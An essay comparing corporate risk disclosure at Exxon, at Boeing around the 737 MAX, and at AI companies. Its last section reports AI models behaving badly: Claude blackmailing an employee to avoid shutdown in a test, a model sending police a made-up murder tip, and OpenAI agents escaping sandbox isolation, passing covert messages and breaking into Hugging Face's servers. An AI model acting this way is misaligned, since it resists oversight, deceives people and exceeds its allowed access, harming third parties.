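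Exxon's scientists also estimated when warming would stand out from the climate's natural variation. Across 11 documents from 1979 to 1985, their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, announced in 1995 that it had detected a human effect. In 2004 ExxonMobil was still telling the public that scientific uncertainties limited anyone's ability to determine the human role in recent climate change.

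These results show that Exxon knew what climate scientists in general knew, which is enough to judge its public statements by, though they count against the idea that it held secret knowledge. Two of the study's three authors, Supran and Oreskes, have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell fossil fuel shares. Readers may reasonably take that into account, but anyone can repeat the calculation because the memos and temperature records are public.

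### What newspaper readers were told

In 2015 InsideClimate News and the Los Angeles Times, the latter working with Columbia University's journalism school, published investigations based on Exxon's internal papers. Supran and Oreskes report in Harvard University's *What Exxon Mobil Didn't Say about Climate Change* that ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999, called the allegations false and "deliberately cherry-picked", and invited people to read the documents and make up their own minds.

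Supran and Oreskes accepted the invitation and did a content analysis, sorting the statements in 187 documents by fixed rules. The documents were 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications such as speeches and conference papers, and 36 advertorials. The advertorials were paid advertisements resembling opinion articles, which Mobil and then ExxonMobil placed in the *New York Times* between 1989 and 2004.

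In each document they marked passages that accepted or doubted that the planet was warming and that people were the cause. They classed a document as accepting if it had only accepting passages, doubting if it had only doubting ones, and mixed if it had both. To allow for reasonable scientific doubt, they excused documents from 1990 or earlier that questioned whether warming was happening, and documents from 1995 or earlier that questioned whether people were responsible. Those were the years when the IPCC first reached each conclusion.

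Among the peer-reviewed publications that took a position, 83% (39 of 47) accepted human-caused warming, as did 80% of the internal documents (16 of 20). Only 12% of the advertorials (3 of 26) accepted it, while 81% (21 of 26) expressed doubt. Of the speeches, conference papers and similar publications, 66% accepted it, 17% expressed doubt and 17% were mixed.

The figure for internal documents depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without it, 61% of the documents count as mixed, 17% as accepting human-caused warming outright and 22% as doubting it. The warning Exxon's managers received was therefore qualified. Their scientists thought warming was likely but were unsure when it would show. However, all but two of the internal documents date from before the IPCC's 1990 report, and the advertisers repeated the doubts after much of the reason for them had gone. In 1997 alone,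 Mobil ran nine advertorials that expressed doubt.

Some of the advertising also misused other people's research. In 2000 ExxonMobil published an advertorial called "Unsettled Science" with a graph of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, in the western North Atlantic. The graph was by Lloyd Keigwin, an oceanographer at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution. He called the company's use of it "very misleading", because one part of the ocean does not represent the whole planet and his results had no bearing on whether people were causing global warming.

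Exxon and Mobil had merged by 2001, so a comparison from that year does not risk confusing the two companies. That year Haroon Kheshgi, ExxonMobil's principal climate scientist, co-authored the IPCC's summary for policymakers, which attributed most of the warming of the previous 50 years to human activities. The company said in a press release to journalists that same year that there was "no consensus about long-term climate trends and what causes them".

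The policy behind such statements went back at least to 1988, when an Exxon employee proposed in an internal memo that the company "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. Brown & Williamson's staff had recommended much the same for cigarettes in 1969.

### Whether Exxon suppressed its research

ExxonMobil rejects the allegation that it "suppressed climate change research", and points to more than 50 peer-reviewed articles by its scientists. It has a good case on this narrow point. The 1985 forecast that scored 99% appeared in a government report, and Kheshgi contributed to the IPCC's 1995 and 2001 reports. Even the commercially awkward idea that climate policy might leave some oil and coal in the ground appears in seven peer-reviewed publications and ten others. Supran and Oreskes ask whether the company misled people about the science, and accept that suppression is not the issue.

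The defence does not answer that charge. Supran and Oreskes estimate that a typical scientific article had tens to hundreds of readers, while the advertorials ran in newspapers that could reach millions. None of the advertorials mentioned that fossil fuel reserves might become unusable. A shareholder or voter who read the newspaper but not the journals would have got nearly the opposite impression of the science from the one company scientists gave their colleagues. Because Exxon's scientists had published the findings that its advertisements contradicted, "suppressed" fits Exxon less well than it fits Philip Morris.

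### The argument over the coding

Vijay Swarup, ExxonMobil's vice president for research and development, criticized the 2017 study in the journal that had published it. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* quotes his claim that the study had "at least two methodological flaws". He objected that Supran and Oreskes had examined less than 3% of the available advertorials, and that they had conflated Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999. The second objection matters because Mobil placed the pre-merger advertorials, while Exxon did most of the early internal research.

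Swarup also cited a review by Kimberly Neuendorf of Cleveland State University, a specialist in content analysis whose work Supran and Oreskes had cited. According to The American Spectator's *The #ExxonKnew Climate Change Smear Campaign*, she wrote that their study lacked reliability, validity and objectivity.

Supran and Oreskes (2020) replied in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* that most of the company's advertorials had nothing to do with climate. They also published an addendum based on a search of 1,448 advertisements. In the period they had originally studied, 39 of these took a position on human-caused warming, and 72% of the 39 expressed doubt, which is lower than the original 81% but still a majority. Over all years the share falls to 51%, partly because later advertisements discussed ways to cut emissions and mostly implicitly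 accepted the science.

According to the addendum, 12 of the 16 ExxonMobil advertorials that took a position between 2000 and 2004, after the merger, expressed doubt. Mobil had also known about the risk. Its staff wrote in a 1983 report that a doubling of carbon dioxide might warm the world by 1.7 to 3.3°C, and that governments might respond by restricting fossil fuels.

The reply to Neuendorf is weaker. Supran and Oreskes point out that ExxonMobil hired her to write the review for use in lawsuits, and that it never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Those are reasons to read the review carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong. The 2017 paper contains a better answer. One author coded all the documents, then both independently coded a random 36 of them and agreed on 89% of the overall classifications of human-caused warming. But the coders were also the study's authors, and they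 could almost certainly tell which texts were advertisements. A repeat by people with no stake in the result would settle more than either side's remarks about the other's funding. Supran and Oreskes have published the passages behind each classification, and they say that Swarup did not dispute any of those in the original study.

### In court

ExxonMobil won the most prominent case to reach a verdict. New York's attorney general began investigating the company in 2015 under the Martin Act, a state law against securities fraud, and later sued, arguing that it had misled investors about how it accounted for the future cost of climate regulation. In December 2019, Justice Barry Ostrager ruled that the state had not proved this. He also wrote that the case was about securities fraud, not climate change, and that he was not absolving the company of responsibility for its emissions. The ruling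 did not address whether ExxonMobil's advertisements had misled the public about the climate.

Cities, counties, states and tribes have brought suits that do raise that question. In the leading suit, filed in 2018, the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor. According to Reuters' *US Supreme Court to hear Exxon and Suncor bid* (2026), the city and county accuse the companies of misleading the public about how their products contribute to climate change, and want them to help pay for repairs, emergency management and damage to health. The companies deny wrongdoing.

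Eight years later, the parties are still arguing over whether the suit can go ahead. The companies say federal law governs pollution that crosses state borders, so a state court cannot award damages for it. Colorado's Supreme Court rejected that argument in May 2025. *U.S. Supreme Court to hear bid by oil companies* (Colorado Politics, 2026) quotes Justice Richard Gabriel, who wrote that a lawsuit is not regulation "merely because it might have an impact" on how companies behave. A dissenting judge predicted "regulatory chaos" if every local government could sue. In similar cases, Hawaii's Supreme Court let Honolulu's suit proceed, while a federal appeals court ruled against New York City.

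The US Supreme Court heard the companies' appeal on 5 October 2026. Justice Brett Kavanaugh said repeatedly that earlier decisions had made interstate pollution a federal matter, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*. Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Justices Skeptical of Big Oil Bid* (2026) reports that Justice Elena Kagan called the climate suits "Chapter 3" after those against tobacco and opioid companies, and asked why federal law would block these when it had not blocked the others. Justice Samuel Alito is not taking part. If the other eight justices split 4–4, the Colorado ruling stands and Boulder's suit continues.

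The court had still not ruled on 20 November, when *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026) discussed what it might decide. The article noted that two federal district courts had recently struck down a New York law on liability for greenhouse gas emissions. Four days later, a court official in Washington state refused oil companies a quick appeal in a deception suit by two Native American tribes, according to *Oil Titans Lose Quick Appeal Bid In Wash. Tribal Climate Case* (Adlin, 2026). *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026) estimates that more than two dozen other suits depend on the Boulder decision, while Common Dreams puts the number at nearly 60. If Boulder wins, it would still have to prove the deception.

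### Did any Exxon scientist warn the public?

Exxon's scientists described the danger in public, though readers had to know where to look. A 1980 publication in Supran and Oreskes' sample of company-linked work called the likely net effects of warming harmful to the stability of human and natural communities. Another, from 1984, called it disconcerting that maps of a warmer world showed both superpowers losing much of their rainfall. Both warned about fossil fuels, and so about Exxon's product, but not about Exxon's conduct.

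The best-known accounts do not name any Exxon scientist who told the public at the time that the company's statements contradicted its own research. The 2015 reporters worked from documents and from what former employees remembered decades later. Hoffert, who had modelled the climate with Flannery, testified about the company's forecasts at a House hearing in October 2019, confirming what the documents had already made public.

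The scientists may have stayed silent for several reasons. Their papers were in print and independent researchers were already warning Congress by 1988, so they may have thought the public had the information it needed. Timing probably mattered too, because the internal memos with forecasts end in 1985 and most of the advertorials expressing doubt came after 1995, when some of the people who wrote the memos may have moved on. But Kheshgi, at least, was publishing climate research at the company while the advertorials ran. Some scientists may also have objected privately without the public finding out, since a conversation with a manager leaves no written record and only a few dozen of the company's internal papers on the subject are public.

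Documents have some advantages over a witness. They are dated, and a company cannot discredit them by investigating someone's private life, the way Brown & Williamson tried to discredit Wigand. ExxonMobil could only argue that journalists had selected its documents unfairly. But until someone found the documents, the company could tell newspaper readers that the science was unsettled without anyone from its own laboratories contradicting it.

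No Exxon scientist is known to have spoken up in time, so the Exxon case provides no evidence of how the public would have treated an insider who did.

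## Why Boeing employees' objections did not stop the 737 MAX

Unlike Exxon's scientists, several Boeing employees are known to have objected before the harm occurred, some of them in writing. Their industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has engineers who can assess a design and the power to keep an aircraft on the ground, and a law passed in 2000 protects people in aviation who report safety problems. The 737 MAX still entered service with the flaw that led to two crashes, and the objections that came closest to identifying it never reached the FAA.

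### How the software caused two crashes

The MAX was a new version of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. It had larger engines than the previous model, the 737 NG, and their size and position made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, the software moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

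MCAS originally activated only when it received two signals, a high nose angle and a high G-force. In March 2016 Boeing redesigned it to work at lower speeds, with more power over the stabilizer, using the reading from only one angle sensor. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS did not compare them.

The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a Lion Air MAX with a refurbished sensor that gave false readings. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled against it. A third pilot in the cockpit's spare seat recognised the problem and told them to cut the electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain did not mention in his log entry that they had cut the power. On 29 October 2018, a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java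 Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

Pilots could recover if someone in the cockpit worked out what to do, as the crew that survived did, but Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

### Boeing staff acting for the regulator

The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's engineers judge on the agency's behalf whether a design meets the rules. Boeing calls them authorized representatives. They are Boeing employees, but in this role they are supposed to represent the FAA.

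Delegation has existed in some form for about a century, and it is practical because the people who know most about a new aircraft usually work for the company building it. But the FAA had stopped directly supervising the individual engineers who acted on its behalf and instead oversaw the company's system as a whole. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), the FAA's Seattle office had 25 engineers and technical project managers to oversee about 1,500 such engineers at Boeing. With one official for every 60 of them, the FAA depended on these engineers to pass on bad news.

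In November 2016 Boeing surveyed the people who represented the FAA inside the company. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. A letter by the committee's leaders, DeFazio and Larsen, describes this as a survey of employees, which makes it sound broader than it was. The results are more troubling coming from this narrower group, because the FAA relied on them to act on its behalf.

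The committee's staff documented four cases in which representatives on the MAX programme failed to represent the FAA's interests. One concerned a cockpit alert that should have warned pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing discovered in August 2017 that the alert did not work on most MAX aircraft, and a representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash, when it had already delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

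At the FAA, managers sometimes overruled their own staff in Boeing's favour, for example over lightning protection on the Boeing 787. In a draft FAA survey from 2020, 49% of respondents believed that the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason employees don't report them.

### What the FAA heard about MCAS

Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the 737 NG to be able to switch to the MAX without training in a flight simulator. Under a 2011 contract, it had to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required that training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and an option on 191 more, so a training requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told House committee staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design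 objective".

A new flight-control system, MCAS, put that objective at risk. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe it as an addition to the existing speed trim system, because presenting it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed to this, and committee staff found no evidence that the representative told the FAA.

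The FAA also did not hear about the test that a Boeing pilot called "catastrophic". In a simulator in November 2012, the pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, while federal guidance assumes pilots respond within four. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew of it. Boeing said it had no duty to share those documents. The committee's staff accepted that but called the failure to disclose the test inexcusable and argued for a rule requiring such disclosures.

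Some of the representatives did question the design. In December 2015 one asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, a representative raised concerns about false sensor readings and about whether pilots could cope if the system kept activating. Colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted these concerns. Another engineer asked about the repeated activations and got the answer "I don't think this is safety", except that a pilot fighting the system might gradually put the aircraft badly out of trim, which is close to what happened on both of the flights that later crashed.

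These objections came more than two years before the first crash and concerned its direct cause, so they matter more than the better-known warnings that followed. The Boeing employee who raised the concerns in June 2016 formally represented the FAA but did not pass them on to it. The concerns also did not reach everyone at Boeing who needed to know about them. Teal had approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond.

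Hours after the MCAS redesign won approval in March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee's staff could not tell whether anyone at Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. In 2022, a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot who sent the request, of charges that he had deceived the FAA. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes either. If so, Boeing's main contact with the FAA on training could not have warned the agency about them.

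### The messages Boeing released in 2020

In January 2020 Boeing released internal messages that it had given to Congress. In one from March 2017, Forkner wrote that Boeing would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to require simulator training. That December he boasted of saving the company "a sick amount of $$$$" by talking airlines out of this training. In other messages, one employee wrote that clowns supervised by monkeys had designed the MAX, and another said they would not put their family on a MAX flown by pilots trained on its simulator.

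The employees wrote these messages before the crashes. The messages about training are relevant to the cause, since better-informed pilots might have regained control. Most of the insults do not identify the MCAS fault, and the employees who wrote them were complaining to colleagues who could do little about it. Boeing called the messages completely unacceptable and said it was confident that its simulators worked. The messages are good evidence of how some staff regarded the regulator, but nobody outside Boeing could have acted on them before the fleet had been grounded for ten months, because nobody outside had seen them.

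### Ed Pierson's warnings about the factory

Ed Pierson was a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington. On 9 June 2018, more than four months before the first crash, he emailed Scott Campbell, who ran the 737 programme. Pierson wrote that schedule pressure was damaging quality, that "all my internal warning bells are going off" and that he hesitated to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. He recommended stopping the production line.

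Campbell met Pierson five weeks later. Pierson recalls telling him that the armed forces would halt production over such problems, and Campbell replying that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Only Pierson's account of the conversation is public. Boeing increased production and brought back retired employees to keep the line moving.

After the Lion Air crash, Pierson took his concerns to the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2018 and discussed them with the general counsel, Michael Luttig, according to FlightGlobal. Pierson's lawyer, Havian (2019), wrote that Luttig spoke to Pierson several times and asked for his recommendations, but Boeing again declined to stop the production line. After the second crash, Pierson or his lawyer contacted the FAA, the Department of Transportation and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Havian says the NTSB ignored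 Pierson at first and that an investigator spoke to him on 26 June 2019. That December, Pierson told the House committee about the "alarming state" of the factory in 2018 (*Statement of Edward F. Pierson*, 2019).

Pierson's warning therefore came in time, but its connection to the crashes is doubtful. He had described rushed work, not MCAS. He later asked for airlines to inspect their angle sensors, in case the factory's problems had affected them. Boeing told KIRO 7 that any link between production and the crashes was "completely unfounded". For Lion Air the evidence largely supports Boeing, because the failed sensor was a replacement that a Florida repair company had rebuilt. The Ethiopian case is less clear, because Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault dating from production, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably struck the sensor. Stopping the production line would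 have delayed some deliveries, but it would not have changed the software.

### Curtis Ewbank's complaint

Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who studied past accidents to make new aircraft safer, had worked with colleagues on a list of improvements for the MAX. One was synthetic airspeed, which calculates an aircraft's speed from its angle of attack, weight and other data. The flight computer compares the result with the speed from the ordinary pressure sensors. If the two disagree, it keeps automatic systems from using the data. Boeing had already installed a version on the 787.

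Managers rejected the idea twice because of "cost and potential (pilot) training impact", according to the ethics complaint that Ewbank later filed inside Boeing. Teal turned it down the third time. *Boeing whistleblower* (Gates, Miletich and Kamb, 2019) dates the proposal to around 2014, but House committee staff found emails about it from 2013. Ewbank left Boeing in 2015, partly in frustration, and returned in November 2018. He filed the complaint in April 2019, seven weeks after the second crash.

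The proposal for synthetic airspeed came before the crashes but was not a warning about MCAS, which then still had its milder original design. Ewbank's complaint did concern the cause of the crashes, but he filed it after both had happened. He wrote that nobody could say for certain that synthetic airspeed would have saved the aircraft. Two former colleagues thought it probably would have, because it could have detected the false sensor readings. Ray Craig, a former chief pilot on the MAX, remembered the system as less ready than its supporters believed and said that Boeing dealt with anything it considered a safety issue. Gates and colleagues point out that Boeing also had a simpler option, which was to have MCAS compare the readings from its two angle sensors.

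Ewbank also alleged that a manager chose not to tell the European aviation regulator about five incidents on earlier 737s that resembled ones the regulator was asking about. Ewbank expected retaliation and said that colleagues with similar concerns feared for their jobs. Boeing declined to discuss the complaint, citing confidentiality. The FBI interviewed Ewbank, according to The Herald's *Boeing whistleblower alleges systemic problems with 737 Max*. He wrote to senators on 5 June 2020, and his letter is in the record of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 116-588*.

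### The months between the crashes

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA no longer needed a Boeing employee to tell it that MCAS was dangerous. In December 2018 its own analysts estimated that, without a software fix, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. Because the estimate covered decades, it might have implied a fairly small risk during the few months the agency expected to wait, but the FAA was still risking the lives of passengers who knew nothing about the estimate.

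Pilots also learned about MCAS late. The first advisories from Boeing and the FAA, in November 2018, did not name the system, and the FAA had deleted a reference to it from a draft. Boeing described MCAS to airlines a few days later, after they asked. In January 2019 it still defended leaving MCAS out of training. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

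Democratic staff wrote the House committee's report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But in December 2020 a Senate committee chaired by Republican Roger Wicker judged the FAA similarly. Its investigators drew on dozens of whistleblowers and found significant lapses in oversight and failed leadership at the agency (Connecticut Public, 2020).

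### What whistleblower law could and could not do

The 2000 law, known as AIR21, bars airlines and their contractors from punishing employees who report safety violations to their employer or the government. An employee who suffers retaliation has 90 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the employer to reinstate them and pay lost wages. The law did not name aircraft manufacturers, so protection for Boeing's staff was less certain.

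Clearer protection might have encouraged the representatives who feared the consequences of reporting pressure, but it would probably have done little for Pierson. Boeing's managers and general counsel listened to him but kept the production line running, and AIR21 does not require a company to act on a warning. The representative who questioned MCAS in 2016 raised a technical concern with colleagues who did not share it, and may not have thought of whistleblowing. An expert regulator and a legal channel for complaints existed, but neither helped with a warning that stayed in an engineering discussion. A bill proposed in Congress to protect AI workers would mainly ban retaliation, and a law that did only that would have the same limit.

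Congress tried to address both problems in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Pierson and Ewbank were among the whistleblowers who helped to shape it. The act extended whistleblower protection to the employees, contractors and suppliers of aircraft manufacturers. It also required the FAA to approve the individual engineers who act on its behalf and to assign safety advisers who communicate with them directly, so that they can raise concerns outside the company. Before the FAA can delegate work on a safety-critical feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond to that feature, such as the expectation that pilots would respond to MCAS in four seconds.

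A year later the FAA had missed several deadlines, including one for a review of its own staffing. Richard Kucera, a former engineer at the engine maker GE Aviation, told the Senate committee that his job had been both to prepare engines to pass a test and to conduct the test on the FAA's behalf. According to Flying's *Senate Committee’s 737 Max Report Critical of FAA, Boeing*, Boeing responded to the committee's report by saying that employees could raise concerns confidentially or anonymously and that it protected them from retaliation. An expert panel required by the 2020 act nonetheless criticized Boeing's safety culture, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Statement on Independent Expert Panel Report Critical of Boeing Safety Culture*.

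### Barnett, Salehpour and the door plug

John Barnett had been a quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina. He said workers had left metal shavings near flight-control wiring, that faulty parts had gone missing and might have ended up in aircraft, and that about a quarter of the emergency oxygen systems he tested did not work. In 2017 the FAA confirmed part of this, finding that Boeing could not account for at least 53 faulty parts. Boeing admitted some oxygen bottles from a supplier had failed but denied installing them, and it rejected his wider claims.

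Barnett filed an AIR21 complaint that year, alleging that Boeing had retaliated against him. The Labor Department's investigators sided with Boeing, and he appealed. He was still giving evidence in the case when he died in March 2024, and police concluded that he had killed himself. By then the case had gone seven years without a final decision, a long time under a law meant to reassure people deciding whether to speak.

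In April 2024 Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, told a Senate subcommittee that workers had not properly filled small gaps where sections of the 787's fuselage join, and that the structure might wear out early as a result. He also said Boeing had transferred and threatened him for objecting. Boeing replied it had put a fuselage through 165,000 simulated flights without finding fatigue. Both sides agreed that the gaps existed, since Boeing had stopped delivering 787s for more than a year to deal with them, but they disagreed over whether the gaps were dangerous. Investigators have not attributed any crash to the defects either man described.

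On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The NTSB found that Boeing workers at Renton had removed the plug for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place, and that no record of the removal existed. In June 2025 it blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers, and said that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed. The incident showed that poor work at Renton could put passengers in danger, as Pierson had warned in 2018, though it does not show that factory problems caused the earlier crashes.

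### The criminal case and the FAA's oversight

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA about MCAS but agreed not to prosecute if the company paid a settlement and complied with anti-fraud rules for three years. The door plug blew out two days before that period ended in January 2024. Paul Cassell, the lawyer for the victims' families, writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that prosecutors declared Boeing in breach that May. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms.

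In May 2025, under a new administration, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. Boeing agreed to pay the families another $444.5 million, pay a $243.6 million fine, and spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November. According to Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no power to refuse it. Prosecutors had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing. The company's lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 families actively supported the deal, as WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports.

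Thirty-one other families asked the US appeals court to revive the criminal case against Boeing (Yamat, *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court to revive*). The court refused on 31 March 2026. In May it declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* describes the criminal case as over. No jury has decided whether Boeing as a company deceived the FAA.

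After the door plug failure, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, then raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. It had also taken back the job of issuing each new MAX's final safety certificate, and in September 2025 it let Boeing resume part of that work. That same month it proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations, some connected with the door plug. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague acting for the FAA to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, although the colleague had found that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

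## What AI companies publish and withhold about risk

Tobacco executives and ExxonMobil's advertisements played down dangers that the companies' own scientists took seriously. The heads of the leading AI companies, by contrast, have said for years that their products might cause a catastrophe. Because the general danger is public, "suppressed science" does not describe these companies in quite the way it describes Philip Morris. They could still hide a particular test result, accident or study.

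### What company leaders say openly

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but no executives from Meta did.

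Unlike the cigarette makers' "Frank Statement", this statement concedes the danger. But it contains no evidence and does not commit its signatories to publish test results or stop building anything.

In September 2025, Amodei put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He included severe misuse and the destabilisation of society, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

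Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made the comparison with tobacco himself in a *60 Minutes* interview that November, transcribed in CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning*. His sister Daniela, who co-founded Anthropic, remarked that technology companies rarely talk so much about what could go wrong. Amodei said it was essential, because AI companies could otherwise end up like the cigarette or opioid companies, which knew of dangers and did not talk about them. Talking about dangers is a fairly low standard, since a company can do so in general terms while keeping its data private. Some people in Silicon Valley think Amodei exaggerates the risks to help his business. He replied that outsiders can already verify some of what Anthropic says and that the rest depends on the future, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous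 path*.

Anthropic repeated its warnings to investors in 2026. In *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, Wang and Soni (2026) counted about 80 pages of risks in the 261-page main body of a draft IPO filing, compared with 38 of 277 pages in the equivalent document from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The version that Anthropic filed publicly in October had 93 pages of risks, including warnings that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist being shut down, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic also told investors its models might advance too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

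Companies selling shares must disclose risks, and investors find it harder to sue over a danger the company told them about. Addison Yeaman saw the same advantage in putting a warning on cigarette packets. Even so, Wang and Soni found that few companies, if any, had ever warned investors that their technology might cause human extinction. Anthropic's executives gave that warning in interviews years before they sold any shares, when no lawyer could have required it.

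### System cards and risk reports

System cards contain more specific information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers tests of how the models respond to forbidden requests, how they behave when they use a computer on their own, and whether they cheat on tasks by getting good scores in ways the testers did not intend (reward hacking). It also includes Anthropic's first detailed assessment of misalignment, a model's tendency to act against the wishes of the people who build or use it.

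Anthropic publishes some unflattering findings. In one test, its researchers gave Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. Claude could read in the emails that someone was about to shut it down, and that the only employee who could prevent this was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose him. Anthropic reported that nearly all the popular models it tested from other companies also used blackmail, and that Claude stopped after the company made changes. Anthropic's staff explained the blackmail result on national television, whereas Philip Morris kept Mele's tolerance study out of print.

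The developer still chooses most of the tests and writes the card. When the interview aired, Congress had passed no law requiring AI companies to test their models for safety. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but they do those assessments themselves and may leave trade secrets out of what they publish.

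Safety testers may also have little time. OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in 2024, according to unnamed sources cited by Fortune (2024). A system card can describe nine days of testing accurately and still miss a great deal. Tests before release cannot anticipate every use either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, covers its safety when working autonomously. Nine months later, that model sent the police a made-up tip about a murder.

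Developers have also begun to publish broader risk reports, which can cover the dangers of models they use only internally. In one report, Anthropic explains that it removed some text because it might help people misuse AI, and some because it was commercially sensitive and its public benefit was too small to justify releasing it. The company's technical employees can see the full version. Anthropic also promised to show it to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

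METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got more access. For a 2026 report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could release but had no editorial control over the public report. Outside researchers have much more freedom under these terms than they had under the tobacco industry's "special projects", but the arrangement is voluntary.

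### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task on their own, and tried to isolate them from the internet and from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how the agents got around this isolation. They could reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and they found that they could leave each other messages in the names of directories they created on it. They also made the server send requests to the internet for them. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face on the public internet. By the next day agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

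OpenAI did not notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face for eight days. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents. The company connected them with the intrusion on 20 July, said so publicly the next day, and published a full technical report on 26 August.

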